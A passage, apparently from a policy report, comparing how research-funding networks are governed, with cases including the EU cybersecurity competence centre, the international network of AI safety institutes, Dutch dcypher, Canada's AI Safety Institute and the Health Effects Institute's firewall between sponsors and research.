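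Provan and Kenis proposed that each form works best under different conditions.

| Form | Trust | Number of members | Agreement on goals | Need for coordinating skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared governance | Most members trust most others | Few | High | Low |
| Lead organisation | Low among members, but centred on the leader | Moderate | Moderately low | Moderate |
| Separate administrative organisation | Moderate | Moderate to many | Moderately high | High |

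Members who govern a network together rely on each other directly, so trust needs to be widespread. A network run by a lead organisation needs less trust, because each member deals mainly with the leader. A network run by a separate body needs more trust than one run by a lead organisation, because the members must supervise the body's staff together. It also needs a core of members who agree on enough to sit on the body's board. A lead organisation can make decisions for members who cannot settle their disputes, although Provan and Kenis doubted that such a network would last.

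A network needs more coordination skills when its members' work is closely linked. If one team's results feed into another's, somebody has to check quality, apply for grants and resolve conflicts. The members of a shared network may not know how to do this, and a lead organisation may have the wrong skills. A separate body can hire the people it needs.

By this reasoning, companies and governments that distrust each other but trust one agency should let it lead. The Alignment Project's backers did roughly that with the UK AI Security Institute. A network led by one member may come to serve that member's needs, however, and the others may then lose interest. Under shared governance, members tire of meetings, a few end up doing most of the work, and the network drifts towards central control anyway.

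Provan and Kenis based these proposals on earlier research and their own observations, and did not test them. In *Modes of network governance revisited*, Van den Oord, Kenis and colleagues (2023) reviewed 184 empirical studies that cited the original article. They concluded that no form is best everywhere, and that systematic evidence on which form works under which conditions was still lacking. 77% of the studies covered networks at only one point in time, and the largest group dealt with health and social work. Kenis co-wrote both articles, so the review is unlikely to be biased against the theory. A research funder can use the conditions as a checklist, but can't rely on them to predict success.

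### Why size matters

In a network of n members, each can form a link with n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 possible links. If all the members work through one separate hub instead, there are only n links.

| Members | Possible links between pairs | Links through a separate hub |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 28 | 8 |
| 16 | 120 | 16 |
| 30 | 435 | 30 |

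The number of possible relationships in a network grows with the square of its membership, so doubling the members roughly quadruples the links. Provan and Kenis wrote that the number grows "exponentially", which overstates the rate. They thought shared governance would work best with fewer than six to eight organisations. The Alignment Project's 16 backers would need 120 links to connect every pair, but only 15 if the AI Security Institute acts as the hub.

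Members can all meet in one room instead of talking in pairs, but the staff time this takes grows faster than the number of members. If each organisation sends one person who speaks for ten minutes, a meeting of four lasts 40 minutes and takes up less than three hours of staff time in total. A meeting of 16 lasts two hours and 40 minutes and takes up almost 43 hours.

A hub reduces the number of conversations members need to have, but each member can still refuse a proposal. If each member has a 95% chance of accepting, independently of the others, four members will all accept 81% of the time, but sixteen will all accept only 44% of the time. A large network that needs everyone's consent will therefore tend to approve proposals that require little of its members. It can avoid this by voting, or by letting some members go ahead without the rest.

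### What 92 cybersecurity networks look like

ECHO, a project with 30 partners from 14 European countries, studied how existing networks organise themselves. It was one of four pilot projects that the EU funded while planning a European network of cybersecurity centres. *Business, Organisational and governance modalities of collaborative cybersecurity networks* (Tagarev, Davis and Cooke, 2021) analysed the data on 92 networks from Europe and elsewhere. Some worked directly on cybersecurity, while others were groups of start-up incubators and technology parks, research networks in other fields, or providers of information services.

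ECHO's partners described each network using a template of 17 questions, which they had first tested on twelve networks. They dropped candidates that published too little about themselves and suggested others instead, so the sample is not random and probably favours networks that are open about their rules.

The researchers then placed the networks on two scales. The first measured how centrally a network provided products and services, from a single point for everything to separate contracts with each member. The second combined a network's funding, from entirely public to entirely commercial, with whether it aimed to make a profit.

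Only 47 networks had usable data on centralisation. Of these, 27 (57%) worked through a single central point and eight left contracts to individual members. Sixty had usable data on funding, and 53 of them were non-profit. Among the non-profits, 22 had a balance of public and commercial money and 19 relied on public money alone. The most common combination, found in 11 of the 47, was a non-profit with only public money and a single central point.

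The study does not establish whether most of the 92 networks work through a single point, because 45 of them have no data on centralisation. The share that do would be 29% if all 45 were decentralised and 78% if all 45 were centralised.

The centralisation scale measures who deals with customers, so it is weak evidence of who sets the research agenda. The networks look much less centralised in how they set that agenda. The most common arrangement, in 43% of cases, gave every member a seat on the senior governing body. The most common voting rule was a simple majority with equal votes.

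Three networks that ECHO put in the same group show how much such labels can hide. Yanakiev (2020), in *A Governance Model of a Collaborative Networked Organization for Cybersecurity Research*, classed them all as highly centralised in both their funding and their main decisions:

- NATO's Science and Technology Organization decides by consensus, so any member country can block a decision. NATO pays for the central offices, but countries usually pay for their own scientists to take part.
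- GÉANT, which connects Europe's research computer networks, uses weighted votes and charges its members an annual fee.
- The European Defence Agency's board decides by a qualified majority, but a country can stay out of any project it does not want.

A funder choosing among these models would need to know who can refuse what, which ECHO's two scales do not capture.

ECHO did not measure how well the networks performed, and its data cannot show whether central coordination helps. It mainly studied networks that were still operating, so a form may be common because it succeeds or simply because people often try it. In a hypothetical case, people found 120 centralised networks and 50 decentralised ones, of which 60 and 40 survive. The centralised form is then more common but riskier, with a survival rate of 50% compared with 80% for the decentralised form. Centralised networks may also be common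 because public funders insist on a single point of contact for their own convenience, whether or not it improves the research.

### Federal agencies in the United States

The US Congress funds cybersecurity research through several agencies, including NSF, DARPA and the Department of Homeland Security. Since 1991 agencies have coordinated their computing research through the federal Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme. Officials compare plans in working groups, with support from a small national office that the agencies fund jointly. The office resembles the separate administrative organisation that Provan and Kenis describe, but it cannot allocate research money.

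The Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014 requires the agencies to write a joint research plan and update it every four years. They published plans in 2016, 2019 and 2023. The plans align the agencies' goals, and the agencies report their spending under common headings. The law makes it hard for an agency to stay out entirely. But an agency can comply by listing projects it already intended to fund, and the others cannot make it move money to something else. The White House and Congress, which control its budget, can put far more pressure on it than the other agencies can.

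The agencies have therefore produced shared plans and a shared way of reporting their spending, but even these took time. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the country had neither a prioritised agenda for cybersecurity research nor the database of federally funded research that Congress had required. The later plans set priorities on paper, but it is hard to tell whether they changed which projects received money, because nobody knows what the agencies would have funded without them.

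Coordination on AI is newer. In November 2024, what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation set up a taskforce to test AI models for dangers to national security, with partners including the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. They bring expertise that the center lacks, such as the Energy Department's knowledge of nuclear weapons. The center is in effect a lead organisation, a role that Provan and Kenis thought required enough resources and standing. But it is tiny compared with those departments, which can refuse its requests without much risk.

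An executive order added a clearinghouse in June 2026. A clearinghouse collects information from several bodies and shares it with others, so an agency can take part without giving up any of its research budget. Agencies will usually accept this more readily than paying into a shared fund. But sharing information does not pay for research that every agency has decided not to fund.

### The international network of AI safety institutes

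Nine countries and the EU launched an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. With ten members, the network has 45 possible pairs and is already larger than Provan and Kenis recommended for shared governance. It has no common budget, so each member pays for its own work.

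The members mainly align their testing methods. In joint exercises, several institutes run the same tests on the same AI models, often in different languages, and compare the results. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Swahili, the institutes have to work out whether the model behaves differently in the two languages or the translation changed the test. They had completed three exercises by July 2025, the last on AI agents. They found that small differences in how they set up a test could change the outcome, which matters when comparing scores published by different institutes.

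Members have found it harder to share money. At the launch, governments and other funders made separate pledges totalling more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. Part of the American contribution was to come through USAID, the foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration closed in 2025. Because there was no common budget, the other members had no obligation to cover any shortfall.

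Any member can decline to join an exercise or withhold its results. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The role brought the network closer to having a lead organisation but gave Britain no authority over the other members. It also did not stop the Trump administration from asking AI companies in September 2026 to withhold new models from the British institute. Testing methods are easy to share because an institute loses nothing when another copies them, but governments are much less willing to share early access to a model because it is a national advantage.

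### The Dutch dcypher platform

*Cybersecurity: A State-of-the-art Review* (Silfversten, Jordan et al., 2020) traced Dutch cybersecurity arrangements to the "Polder model", the country's tradition of governing by consensus. Each organisation looks after its own area, and together they are meant to protect the country. The review found that this left roles unclear, made policy slow to adapt and made results hard to evaluate. It covered cybersecurity policy in general, but the country's research platform had similar problems.

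Three Dutch ministries and the national research council founded the platform dcypher, according to Security Delta, a Dutch security organisation. It opened in 2016 to set the agenda for cybersecurity research and higher education and coordinate both, the IT magazine Computable reported. The next year, researchers warned that talent was leaving the country. Later studies found too little expertise and too few products based on Dutch research. In 2020 the government decided to create a new platform and asked five people to design it. They represented five ministries, the applied research institute TNO, university professors, researchers at universities of applied sciences, and cybersecurity companies.

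The plan *Samenwerkingsplatform cybersecurity* (Doijen, Vetjens, van Eeten and colleagues, 2020) credited dcypher with laying a solid foundation but found it too focused on education and research. The new platform would cover everything from teaching to finished products and require more commitment. Anyone with a stake in the field could join for free, but partners would have to contribute money or work to at least one programme. A board of six or seven people would choose a manageable number of themes, about five. A small office would then turn the themes into projects and look for funding.

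The board would control only the platform's own budget, and each funder would keep the final say over its research money. The office would develop a theme only if at least one partner was willing to invest substantially in it. The designers acknowledged that, in a sense, whoever paid would decide which themes mattered most. A question that every funder preferred to avoid would therefore not get past the first stage.

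Funding was the plan's weakest point. The Ministry of Economic Affairs had about €4 million a year for research programmes, and neither the other ministries nor any company had made a firm pledge. The office would cost another €0.5 million to €1 million, or 12.5% to 25% of the programme money, but the designers wanted overheads of no more than 5% to 10%. To stay within 10%, a €1 million office would need €10 million of research to coordinate. The real position was somewhat better, because not all of the office's costs were overheads and the ministry hoped that partners would add to its €4 million.

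Doijen and colleagues warned that the platform would miss its goals without much more investment. They estimated that the Netherlands had spent an average of €7.5 million a year on cybersecurity research and innovation over the previous eight years. Three German institutes alone received about €90 million a year, twelve times as much, though Germany has only about five times the population. Better coordination could not close that gap. The platform's designers also thought companies would invest more readily in AI than in cybersecurity, because companies expected AI to make money and saw security as a cost. They concluded that government would have to lead cybersecurity research.

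Dutch cooperation did lead to some joint work. The designers cited Intersect, a cybersecurity research programme with many government and business partners that was about to start in 2020. They also wanted to keep dcypher's research agenda, its annual symposium and its efforts to match researchers with partners. Two associations of researchers, ACCSS and PRIO, wrote the fourth edition of the agenda, the *National Cybersecurity Research Agenda*. It covers the subjects in which Dutch researchers excel and those they consider urgent. Such a document can help funders, but it does not commit them to pay.

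The new platform evidently kept the name dcypher. In May 2025 the Ministry of Economic Affairs announced that dcypher would close on 1 September, according to RVO's *Cybersecurity support restructured* (2025). Most of its work would go to the Dutch branch of the EU's network of national coordination centres, which would coordinate the funding schemes and help companies and researchers find partners and funding. The ministry presented the change as a way to simplify support.

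The designers had known the risk of depending on one or two funders. They noted that similar Dutch partnerships charged membership fees, which gave them more independence and showed that their members were committed. But they decided not to charge fees at the start because collecting them would have delayed the launch. Their plan left one ministry paying for the office, and five years later that ministry closed it.

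## Mixed arrangements: a central body with national or local nodes

The Dutch office that took over most of dcypher's work is one of 29 national coordination centres, one for each EU country and two for associated countries outside the EU. The centres form a network around the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre (ECCC), an EU body in Bucharest that runs calls for proposals and signs grant agreements. National governments share control of the ECCC's board, and their coordination centres carry out part of its work.

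Companies have a smaller role in the EU's new cybersecurity competence centre than in its 2016 cybersecurity partnership, which the Commission signed with an industry association. Only the EU and its member governments belong to the centre. It is meant to coordinate investment by the EU, national governments and, "indirectly", industry, according to EUR-Lex's *European cybersecurity network and competence centre*. Companies advise the centre and pay part of the cost of their own projects.

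### Who controls the European centre

The Commission proposed the centre in 2018. Two years later, negotiators were still arguing, partly over how to divide the votes, as Agence Europe's *Cybersecurity, still no agreement on Competence Centre after two years of discussions* reported. National governments had agreed on voting rules in July 2020, but the European Parliament had not accepted them. The law passed in May 2021.

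Under the regulation, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2021), each government has one seat on the governing board. The Commission has two seats but casts a single vote. The board tries to reach consensus. If it can't, a proposal needs 75% of all votes, and the total includes the votes of absent members. The weight of each vote depends on the subject.

| Decision | Votes | Needed to pass | Who can block it |
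|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic agenda, choice of director, members of the advisory group | One for each government and one for the Commission | 21 of 28 | Any eight members |
| Work programmes, budget, EU money for joint actions | 26% for the Commission, about 2.7% for each government | The Commission and 18 governments | The Commission alone, or any ten governments |
| Design of a joint action | In proportion to what each participant pays | 75%, if the general rule applies | Depends on the shares |

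The Commission's 26% of the votes gives it a veto, because the 27 governments together have only 74%. They could adopt a strategic agenda against its wishes, but the agenda does not bind the work programmes that determine what gets funded. Governments therefore control less of the spending than their 27 seats suggest, though the Commission has good reason to want a veto because it has to account for the EU budget.

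A joint action is a project that the EU and some of the governments pay for together. Suppose the EU puts €10 million into one, Germany €6 million, Italy €3 million and Estonia €1 million. The Commission then has 50% of the votes and Germany 30%, so they can settle the design together. Without Germany, the Commission could reach only 70%, which is not enough. Italy and Estonia would pay €4 million and have no power to change the result, which gives smaller contributors a reason to stay out.

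The regulation penalizes governments that promise money and do not deliver it. They lose their vote on joint actions until they pay, and the Commission can cut its own contribution in proportion. The companies that delivered about 4% of what they had pledged to Europe's supercomputing partnership apparently faced no comparable penalty. Nobody has yet had to use these penalties at the ECCC, because it had not defined any joint actions by the end of 2025, according to the ECCC's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026).

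### National centres and industry advisers

Each government chooses a public or majority state-owned body as its national coordination centre. The body may already exist, but it must have access to cybersecurity expertise. It helps local companies and universities apply for EU money, tells the ECCC about national needs and spreads the results of research. It can also use money from the ECCC to give its own grants.

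National centres also check organisations that want to join the Cybersecurity Competence Community, a register of companies, universities and others with expertise in the field. Applicants must be based in the EU and know about at least one of six areas, which range from research to ethics. The ECCC has the final role of entering members in the register, and it can remove one on security grounds if the national centre has good reason to object. This makes sensible use of local knowledge, since officials in Tallinn are more likely than those at the ECCC in Bucharest to know who really owns a small Estonian company.

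The community is supposed to exert influence mainly through a Strategic Advisory Group of up to 20 people. They serve for two years, meet at least three times a year and advise on the work programmes, but they have no vote. The regulation bars representatives of companies controlled from outside the EU from the group, so the European subsidiary of an American technology company could join the community but not the advisory group.

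The ECCC did not invite applications for the advisory group until the end of 2025, more than four years after the regulation took effect. The group was meant to advise on the 2025–2027 work programme for Digital Europe, the EU programme that helps put new technology to use, but it did not exist when the board adopted the work programme in March 2025. Companies may have made their views known through their governments or the Commission.

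### From the EU budget to a small company

The regulation allowed the ECCC up to €1.65 billion from Digital Europe, of which at most €32 million could go to administration. In 2025 the centre set aside €10 million of this money for the national centres, in a call for proposals that ran from 12 June to 7 October. Independent experts rank the proposals in calls like this one and the executive director approves the final list, so governments do not vote on individual projects.

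The six winning proposals requested €14.6 million in total, 46% more than the budget. The ECCC apparently covered the difference with money from another topic in the same call, on protecting public bodies from future quantum computers, which had left €5.3 million of its €15 million unspent. Moving the money kept it from going unused but shifted spending from security technology to the organisations that coordinate it. The ECCC's report, finished in June 2026, still described the grant agreements as in progress eight months after the deadline.

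The average request across the six projects was €2.4 million. Suppose the EU gives a national centre that sum to cover half its costs, and the national government pays the other half. The centre spends €3.6 million of the resulting €4.8 million on staff, training and events. It divides the other €1.2 million among 20 small companies, each of which gets €60,000 and adds €60,000 of its own. In this example, €2.4 million from the EU supports €6 million of work.

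How much of the other €3.6 million is new depends on what the government and the companies would have spent anyway. In joint actions, governments can count the costs of their own national centres and other public bodies, minus any EU money, as contributions in kind under the regulation. A government could therefore contribute partly by reporting the salaries of officials it already employed.

Passing money on in this way lets the national centre write a simple call in the local language for companies that would never apply to the ECCC in Bucharest. Bulgaria's centre, for instance, has an online platform for giving money to small companies. But the grants come with a lot of supervision for their size. To receive €60,000, each of the 20 companies in the example would have to accept possible checks by the Commission, the ECCC, the EU's auditors and its anti-fraud office.

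### Who receives the grants

The ECCC also runs calls for Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. The largest topic in 2025 was the use of generative AI in cybersecurity, which received €40 million. The ECCC has much less say in this programme, because the Commission writes the list of topics and the ECCC only contributes to the discussions. The EU's arrangement is therefore more centralised for research funding than for funding to deploy existing technology, over which the ECCC's board has more control.

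| Call | Purpose | Budget | Proposals | Funded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Europe 2024 | Research | €60.4 million | 152 | 12 | 7.9% |
| Horizon Europe 2025 | Research | €90.6 million | 265 | 15 | 5.7% |
| Digital Europe 2024 | Use of technology | €102.8 million | 172 | 32 | 18.6% |
| Digital Europe 2025, first call | Use of technology | €55 million | 61 | 16 | 26.2% |

The research calls were about as competitive as the Alignment Project, which funded 7.5% of its applicants. A consortium seeking research money has to write a full European proposal with roughly a one in seventeen chance of success. A national centre can help improve the proposal, but this doesn't increase the number of grants available.

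In the 2024 Digital Europe call, small companies made up about half of the participants in winning projects and asked for 63% of the money. In that year's Horizon call, their share of the money was 26%.

Some small countries also did well. Cypriot organisations won €10.8 million in the Digital Europe call, three times as much as German ones. That is about €11 per person in Cyprus, which has about a million people, and 4 cents per person in Germany. In the Horizon call, however, German organisations won more than five times as much as Cypriot ones.

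Cypriot organisations took part in more proposals than German ones (73 places against 53), and a larger share of those places were in winning projects (37% against 23%). These figures do not show whether Cyprus's national centre caused the difference. Cypriot organisations may have had good help, or they may depend more on EU money because their own government offers less. Comparing each country's results before and after its national centre opened would be more informative.

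### Staffing and a slow start

In the ECCC's *Draft Single Programming Document 2026-2028* (2025), its director predicted that the centre would finish setting up in 2025 and reach "cruising speed". It came fairly close, having filled 33 of its 37 staff posts by December and lost no staff during the year. It was responsible for 165 Digital Europe projects and 40 Horizon Europe projects, or about 16 for each of the 13 people managing programmes.

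The ECCC still had trouble hiring specialists. Seven of the 15 people it offered jobs in 2025 declined, all for posts such as legal, financial or programme officer. The centre partly blamed the EU's pay formula, which adjusts salaries to the local cost of living and so pays less in Bucharest. It plans to offer higher grades from 2027. Governments choose where to put an EU body through political bargaining, and here the choice made it harder to recruit the people who run the grants.

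The centre committed 89% of the money available for new obligations in 2025 and paid out 69% of the money available for payments. Its own staff, buildings and equipment cost about €4 million out of €179 million, or 2.2%. That share is below the 5% to 10% overheads that the designers of dcypher had hoped for, but it leaves out most of the cost of the 29 national centres and the time governments spend on the board and its six working groups. Including those costs might well reverse the comparison.

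The delays are harder to defend:

- Governments were supposed to name their national centres by the end of 2021, but the last did so in 2023.
- The ECCC gained control of its own budget in September 2024, more than three years after the regulation took effect.
- It moved into permanent offices in April 2025.
- The online register for the community opened in December 2025. Some countries were late in joining because the software their national centres used to connect to it had faults.

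The regulation expires at the end of 2029, so the ECCC spent 38% of its planned term without financial independence. The Commission had to report on the centre's work by June 2024, nearly three months before the centre could manage its own money, so the review could provide little evidence of whether the design worked.

The delay did less damage than these dates suggest, because the Commission ran the calls for proposals in the meantime and researchers still received grants. Shared control was only one cause of the delay. Involving 27 governments led to the long argument over votes and the late nominations, but any new agency would have needed time to find offices, hire staff and set financial rules. The EU could have avoided much of the delay by leaving the money with an existing agency and creating only the national centres.

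### What the national centres have added

The national centres have been busiest with training and events. Those with EU-funded projects reported more than 47 training sessions, 29 cross-border exercises or other activities, and over 23,000 participants. But only six of 18 centres had put technical tools into use, and Iceland's centre accounted for ten of the 19 tools. Luxembourg's platforms served most of the roughly 320 people who formally gained access to cybersecurity facilities through the centres.

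This unevenness is partly a strength, since other countries can copy what Iceland and Luxembourg have built. But it also means the help a company receives depends on where it is. In a survey of 350 people and organisations that closed in March 2026, 85% were not fully aware of what the national centres do, and half were willing to take part in the community. People who answer such a survey probably know more about the subject than most, so awareness among companies in general may be even lower.

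There is less sign of extra money. The ECCC reported no joint actions in 2025, which were the main way for governments to add to its budget. The European Court of Auditors recommended that the centre collect and publish figures on what governments contribute. The centre says it has acted on this and is waiting for the auditors to agree. Governments share the cost of some ordinary projects, but without a total for their contributions, nobody can tell whether the arrangement has raised national spending on cybersecurity.

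So far the European network has probably helped small companies and small countries more than it has helped research. It has given them somewhere nearby to ask for help, and they have received large amounts of Digital Europe money. Setting up the network took several years and added two layers of administration. This may still prove worthwhile if the centres last, because most of the work and expense of setting them up is over.

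### Beyond 2029

The ECCC will start to close at the end of 2029 unless the EU extends its mandate. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act that would give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, more work in certification, warnings about attacks and training. ENISA's budget would be about €49 million a year from 2028 to 2034, 81.5% more than in 2025. The European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), mentions no change to the ECCC's mandate, voting rules or funding.

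The EU's next long-term budget matters more to the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre (ECCC) in Bucharest. The Commission has proposed a European Competitiveness Fund, and in October 2025 the ECCC's board asked a working group to consider what role the ECCC could play in it. If cybersecurity money moved to the new fund, the EU could keep the 29 national centres and replace the ECCC. It could also keep the ECCC and replace the national centres, in which case a national centre that relies on EU grants for half its budget would have trouble surviving.

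### Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research

Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research is a much smaller mixed arrangement. With an initial £8.22 million, the government brought together existing organisations, including GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. The government could therefore begin without passing an Act of Parliament, creating a new agency or waiting for nominations.

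GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre see how hostile states attack British networks, which university researchers seldom can. The universities can recruit doctoral students and publish openly. This kind of arrangement suits security research because officials can suggest a question without revealing everything that prompted it. But it also gives the agencies a strong influence over which questions the universities study.

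No public total appears to exist for what companies have added. They may have paid nothing, or they may have given staff time and equipment that nobody has valued. If they had matched the public money, the laboratory would have £16.4 million in total. If they had added three times as much as the public money, as the EU expected of companies in its 2016 partnership, it would have almost £33 million. The government could publish each company's contribution, with cash and support in kind shown separately. Until it does, the laboratory is better evidence that such a body can combine public expertise than that it can attract private money.

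### Canada's division of work with CIFAR

Canada split its AI Safety Institute's research between two organisations. The government launched the institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The National Research Council, a federal agency, carries out projects that the government asks for. CIFAR, an independent research organisation formerly called the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, runs a programme in which academics propose the projects.

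Under this arrangement, officials can ask the National Research Council whether a particular model can help with a cyberattack, without waiting for an academic to take up the question. CIFAR can pay for work that no department has requested, including research that might embarrass the government. A minister who wanted to drop a subject, as Britain's technology secretary did with bias in 2025, could quickly change the government's own projects but would have to deal with a separate organisation to change CIFAR's.

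CIFAR also had local connections before the institute opened. Since 2017 it has coordinated Canada's national AI strategy with three research institutes, in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. Academics from the University of Toronto and the Université de Montréal lead its safety programme. CIFAR could start with people it had worked with for most of a decade, whereas the ECCC spent years assembling a network. The drawback is that an organisation with so many established contacts may favour them over newcomers, and may favour subjects that the three cities already study.

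Canada's design does not by itself bring in more money, since both parts draw on the same federal budget. CIFAR raises funds from donors and companies for its other work and might do so for AI safety, but it would then face the same questions about sponsors' influence as any other joint fund. Its independence is also limited in a way that governance rules cannot fix, because the C$50 million covers only five years and a future government could end both halves of the programme by not renewing it.

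## Keeping sponsors away from selection and results

CIFAR and the National Research Council spend public money, so Canada has not yet had to protect its AI safety research from a company with a stake in the findings. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) has had to guard against such influence since 1980, because vehicle makers and their regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), share the cost of its studies.

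### Why the vehicle makers agreed

In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make vehicle companies test how their emissions affected health. Greenbaum traced HEI to talks in 1978 and 1979 between the EPA's administrator and the companies' chief executives. The new law probably made agreement easier, because the companies had to do research anyway, and it would be of little use to them if the regulator did not believe the results.

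The board's founding chair was Archibald Cox, the prosecutor whom President Nixon had fired during the Watergate scandal. He held the post until 2001, according to the Health Effects Institute. His record of resisting pressure from the White House must have reassured both government and industry.

### From a question to a published study

The table shows who decides at each stage of HEI's work, according to the Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025).

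| Stage | Who decides | What sponsors may do |
|---|---|---|
| Board | The EPA's administrator and the core industry sponsors must agree on its members | Reject a candidate, but not appoint their own staff |
| Priorities | HEI's research committee | Recommend questions, as other groups also do |
| Selection | Outside experts score proposals, the research committee chooses and the board approves | Nothing |
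| Oversight | The research committee, with outside auditors for some studies | Nothing |
| Review | A separate review committee, advised by outside experts | Nothing |
| Publication | HEI publishes every study with a commentary | Nothing |

The board appoints the research committee and the review committee without consulting the sponsors. The two are separate because the research committee chooses a study and follows it for years, which gives its members a reason to want it to look successful. The review committee, which has no such history with the study, writes a commentary that criticises it and explains what the findings mean, so the final interpretation is not left to the researchers or the sponsors.

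HEI's researchers can publish in journals whenever they like, but they must also give HEI a full report on every analysis they ran. Without this rule, a team could run twenty analyses and report only the two that pleased a sponsor or were most likely to interest a journal. HEI also sends outside auditors to check studies that involve human subjects or may affect regulation.

HEI never recommends policies. Its board fears that if HEI ever called for stricter limits on exhaust, people would read its later findings as a defence of that position. Avoiding recommendations also makes it easier for companies to keep funding it, but means HEI will not object if the EPA ignores its research.

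These rules cost money. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the Health Effects Institute spent $4.8 million on studies in its main research programmes in the year to June 2025, and $1.5 million on planning, selecting, managing and reviewing them. That is 32 cents for each dollar of research. Any funder would have had some of these costs, and review accounted for only about 8 of the 32 cents.

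HEI separates sponsors from its outside reviewers less strictly than from its committees. In its annual report, it thanked the peer reviewers of its energy programme, who included a scientist from ExxonMobil and one from the American Petroleum Institute, both of which fund HEI. Another reviewer worked for the EPA. HEI did not say what each of them reviewed, and they commented but made no decisions. Sponsors' scientists may know more about oil wells than most academics, but a programme that promises to review research independently of its sponsors would do better to find its reviewers elsewhere or publish their comments under their names.

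HEI has nevertheless funded research that its industry sponsors had good reason to avoid. Three teams studied whether very low levels of air pollution cause harm, using data on 68 million Americans, 8 million Canadians and 25 million Europeans. They found higher death rates even where pollution was below the legal limits. In 2025 HEI published a study of birth outcomes which concluded that national exhaust rules had probably helped babies, while local measures against traffic jams had done little. Vehicle makers helped pay for this research even though it supports regulating their products, which suggests that the firewall works.

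### The Six Cities reanalysis

HEI's best-known project was a check of two earlier studies and collected no new pollution data. The EPA had used the studies to justify stricter limits on fine particles, which are small enough to reach deep into the lungs.

*An Association between Air Pollution and Mortality in Six U.S. Cities* (1993), by Dockery, Pope and colleagues at Harvard and elsewhere, followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. Adjusted for smoking and other risks, the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. In 1995, Pope and colleagues found a similar pattern among about 552,000 people the American Cancer Society had recruited for a cancer study.

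The EPA set its new limits in 1997. Companies that would have to pay for cleaner air wanted to see the data, but the Harvard researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. According to Greenbaum, the EPA, industry and Congress called for a reanalysis. Harvard and the American Cancer Society then asked HEI to organise one. HEI set up a panel of experts to oversee the work and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa to do it. The team got access to all the data without making personal records public.

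In the first of two stages, the team compared samples of the data with the original questionnaires and death certificates, and recalculated the main results. It found a few small errors, which hardly changed the results. In the table, 1.26 means the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted place than in the least polluted, and the brackets give the range of statistical uncertainty.

| Study | Original result | HEI's recalculation |
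|---|---|---|
| Six Cities | 1.26 (1.08–1.47) | 1.28 (1.10–1.48) |
| American Cancer Society, fine particles | 1.17 (1.09–1.26) | 1.18 (1.10–1.27) |

The team then looked for other explanations, such as dangerous jobs, poverty, climate and other pollutants. The link between particles and deaths mostly remained, and it was stronger among people with less education. But in the American Cancer Society data, sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal and oil, was also linked to deaths, and the link with particles weakened when the team accounted for this gas. HEI published this finding along with the rest in 2000, even though opponents of the new limits could use it.

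The reanalysis was convincing because critics had joined in requesting it before anyone knew the result, and serious mistakes would have hurt the EPA's case. But it could not make up for anything the original researchers had failed to measure, and it did not end the political dispute. In 2013 the House science committee subpoenaed the EPA for data from the same two studies. Independent checking can settle whether researchers' calculations were correct, but opponents of a regulation may have other reasons to keep objecting.

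### HEI's income and the EPA's budget

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) "typically" receives balanced funding from the EPA and the vehicle industry, according to its *HEI Sponsors*, but the latest accounts probably contain an exception.

| Income | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for the core programme on air pollution | $4.3 million | $2.2 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.4 million | $5.1 million |
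| Industry | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
| Other | $1.0 million | $0.6 million |
| Total | $13.0 million | $13.3 million |

HEI's income in the second year was fairly balanced, with 56% from the EPA and 40% from industry. But the EPA's core grants had fallen by almost half. If all the industry money went to the core programme, companies paid for about 70% of it. The true share was probably lower, because HEI's industry figure combines money from vehicle makers with money from oil companies, which support its energy research.

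HEI also spent $2.5 million more than it received. Its net assets fell from $10.6 million to $5.9 million in two years, so it could not run such deficits for long.

Some of the fall in core grants may be due to timing, because the EPA's previous award ended in March 2025 and the next began that September. But the new award is also smaller. The previous one was worth $25 million over five years, according to EPA's *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)*, the same sum that Environmental Protection's *EPA Awards $25M to Support HEI Research on Air Quality* reported in 2011. The new one is worth $15 million over five years, according to HigherGov, a website that republishes federal spending data. With the new award, HEI's core public funding has fallen by 40%, before inflation. If industry kept paying $5.3 million a year and all of it went to the core programme, companies would provide 64% of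 the programme's funding.

The White House wants much deeper cuts to research. EPA (2026) asked Congress to reduce its air and energy research budget from $96.0 million to $32.8 million in the 2027 financial year, end a large programme of outside grants and concentrate on "internally driven research". HEI is less exposed to these cuts because its new award comes from the EPA's Office of Air and Radiation, not from the research office. The EPA said in July 2025 that it would close the research office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump EPA Cuts and Layoffs Rejected by Senate Spending Panel* (2025). HigherGov also lists HEI's full $15 million as obligated, meaning that the government has committed to pay it, although the EPA could still try to terminate the award.

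Congress has resisted such cuts before. The White House sought almost the same reduction for 2026, from $96 million to $33 million, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), but the research budget stayed at $96 million. *'Practical stewardship'* (Yachnin, Bogardus and Picon, 2026) reported that House Republicans proposed deep cuts to science for 2027, though smaller than the president's. HEI's energy contracts may be a bigger worry than its core award, because they brought in more than twice as much EPA money in the year to June 2025.

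### Two programmes on mobile phones

Mobile phones raised a similar problem in the 1990s, when people began to worry that radio waves from handsets might cause brain tumours. American companies paid for a research programme alone, while in Britain government and industry paid for one together.

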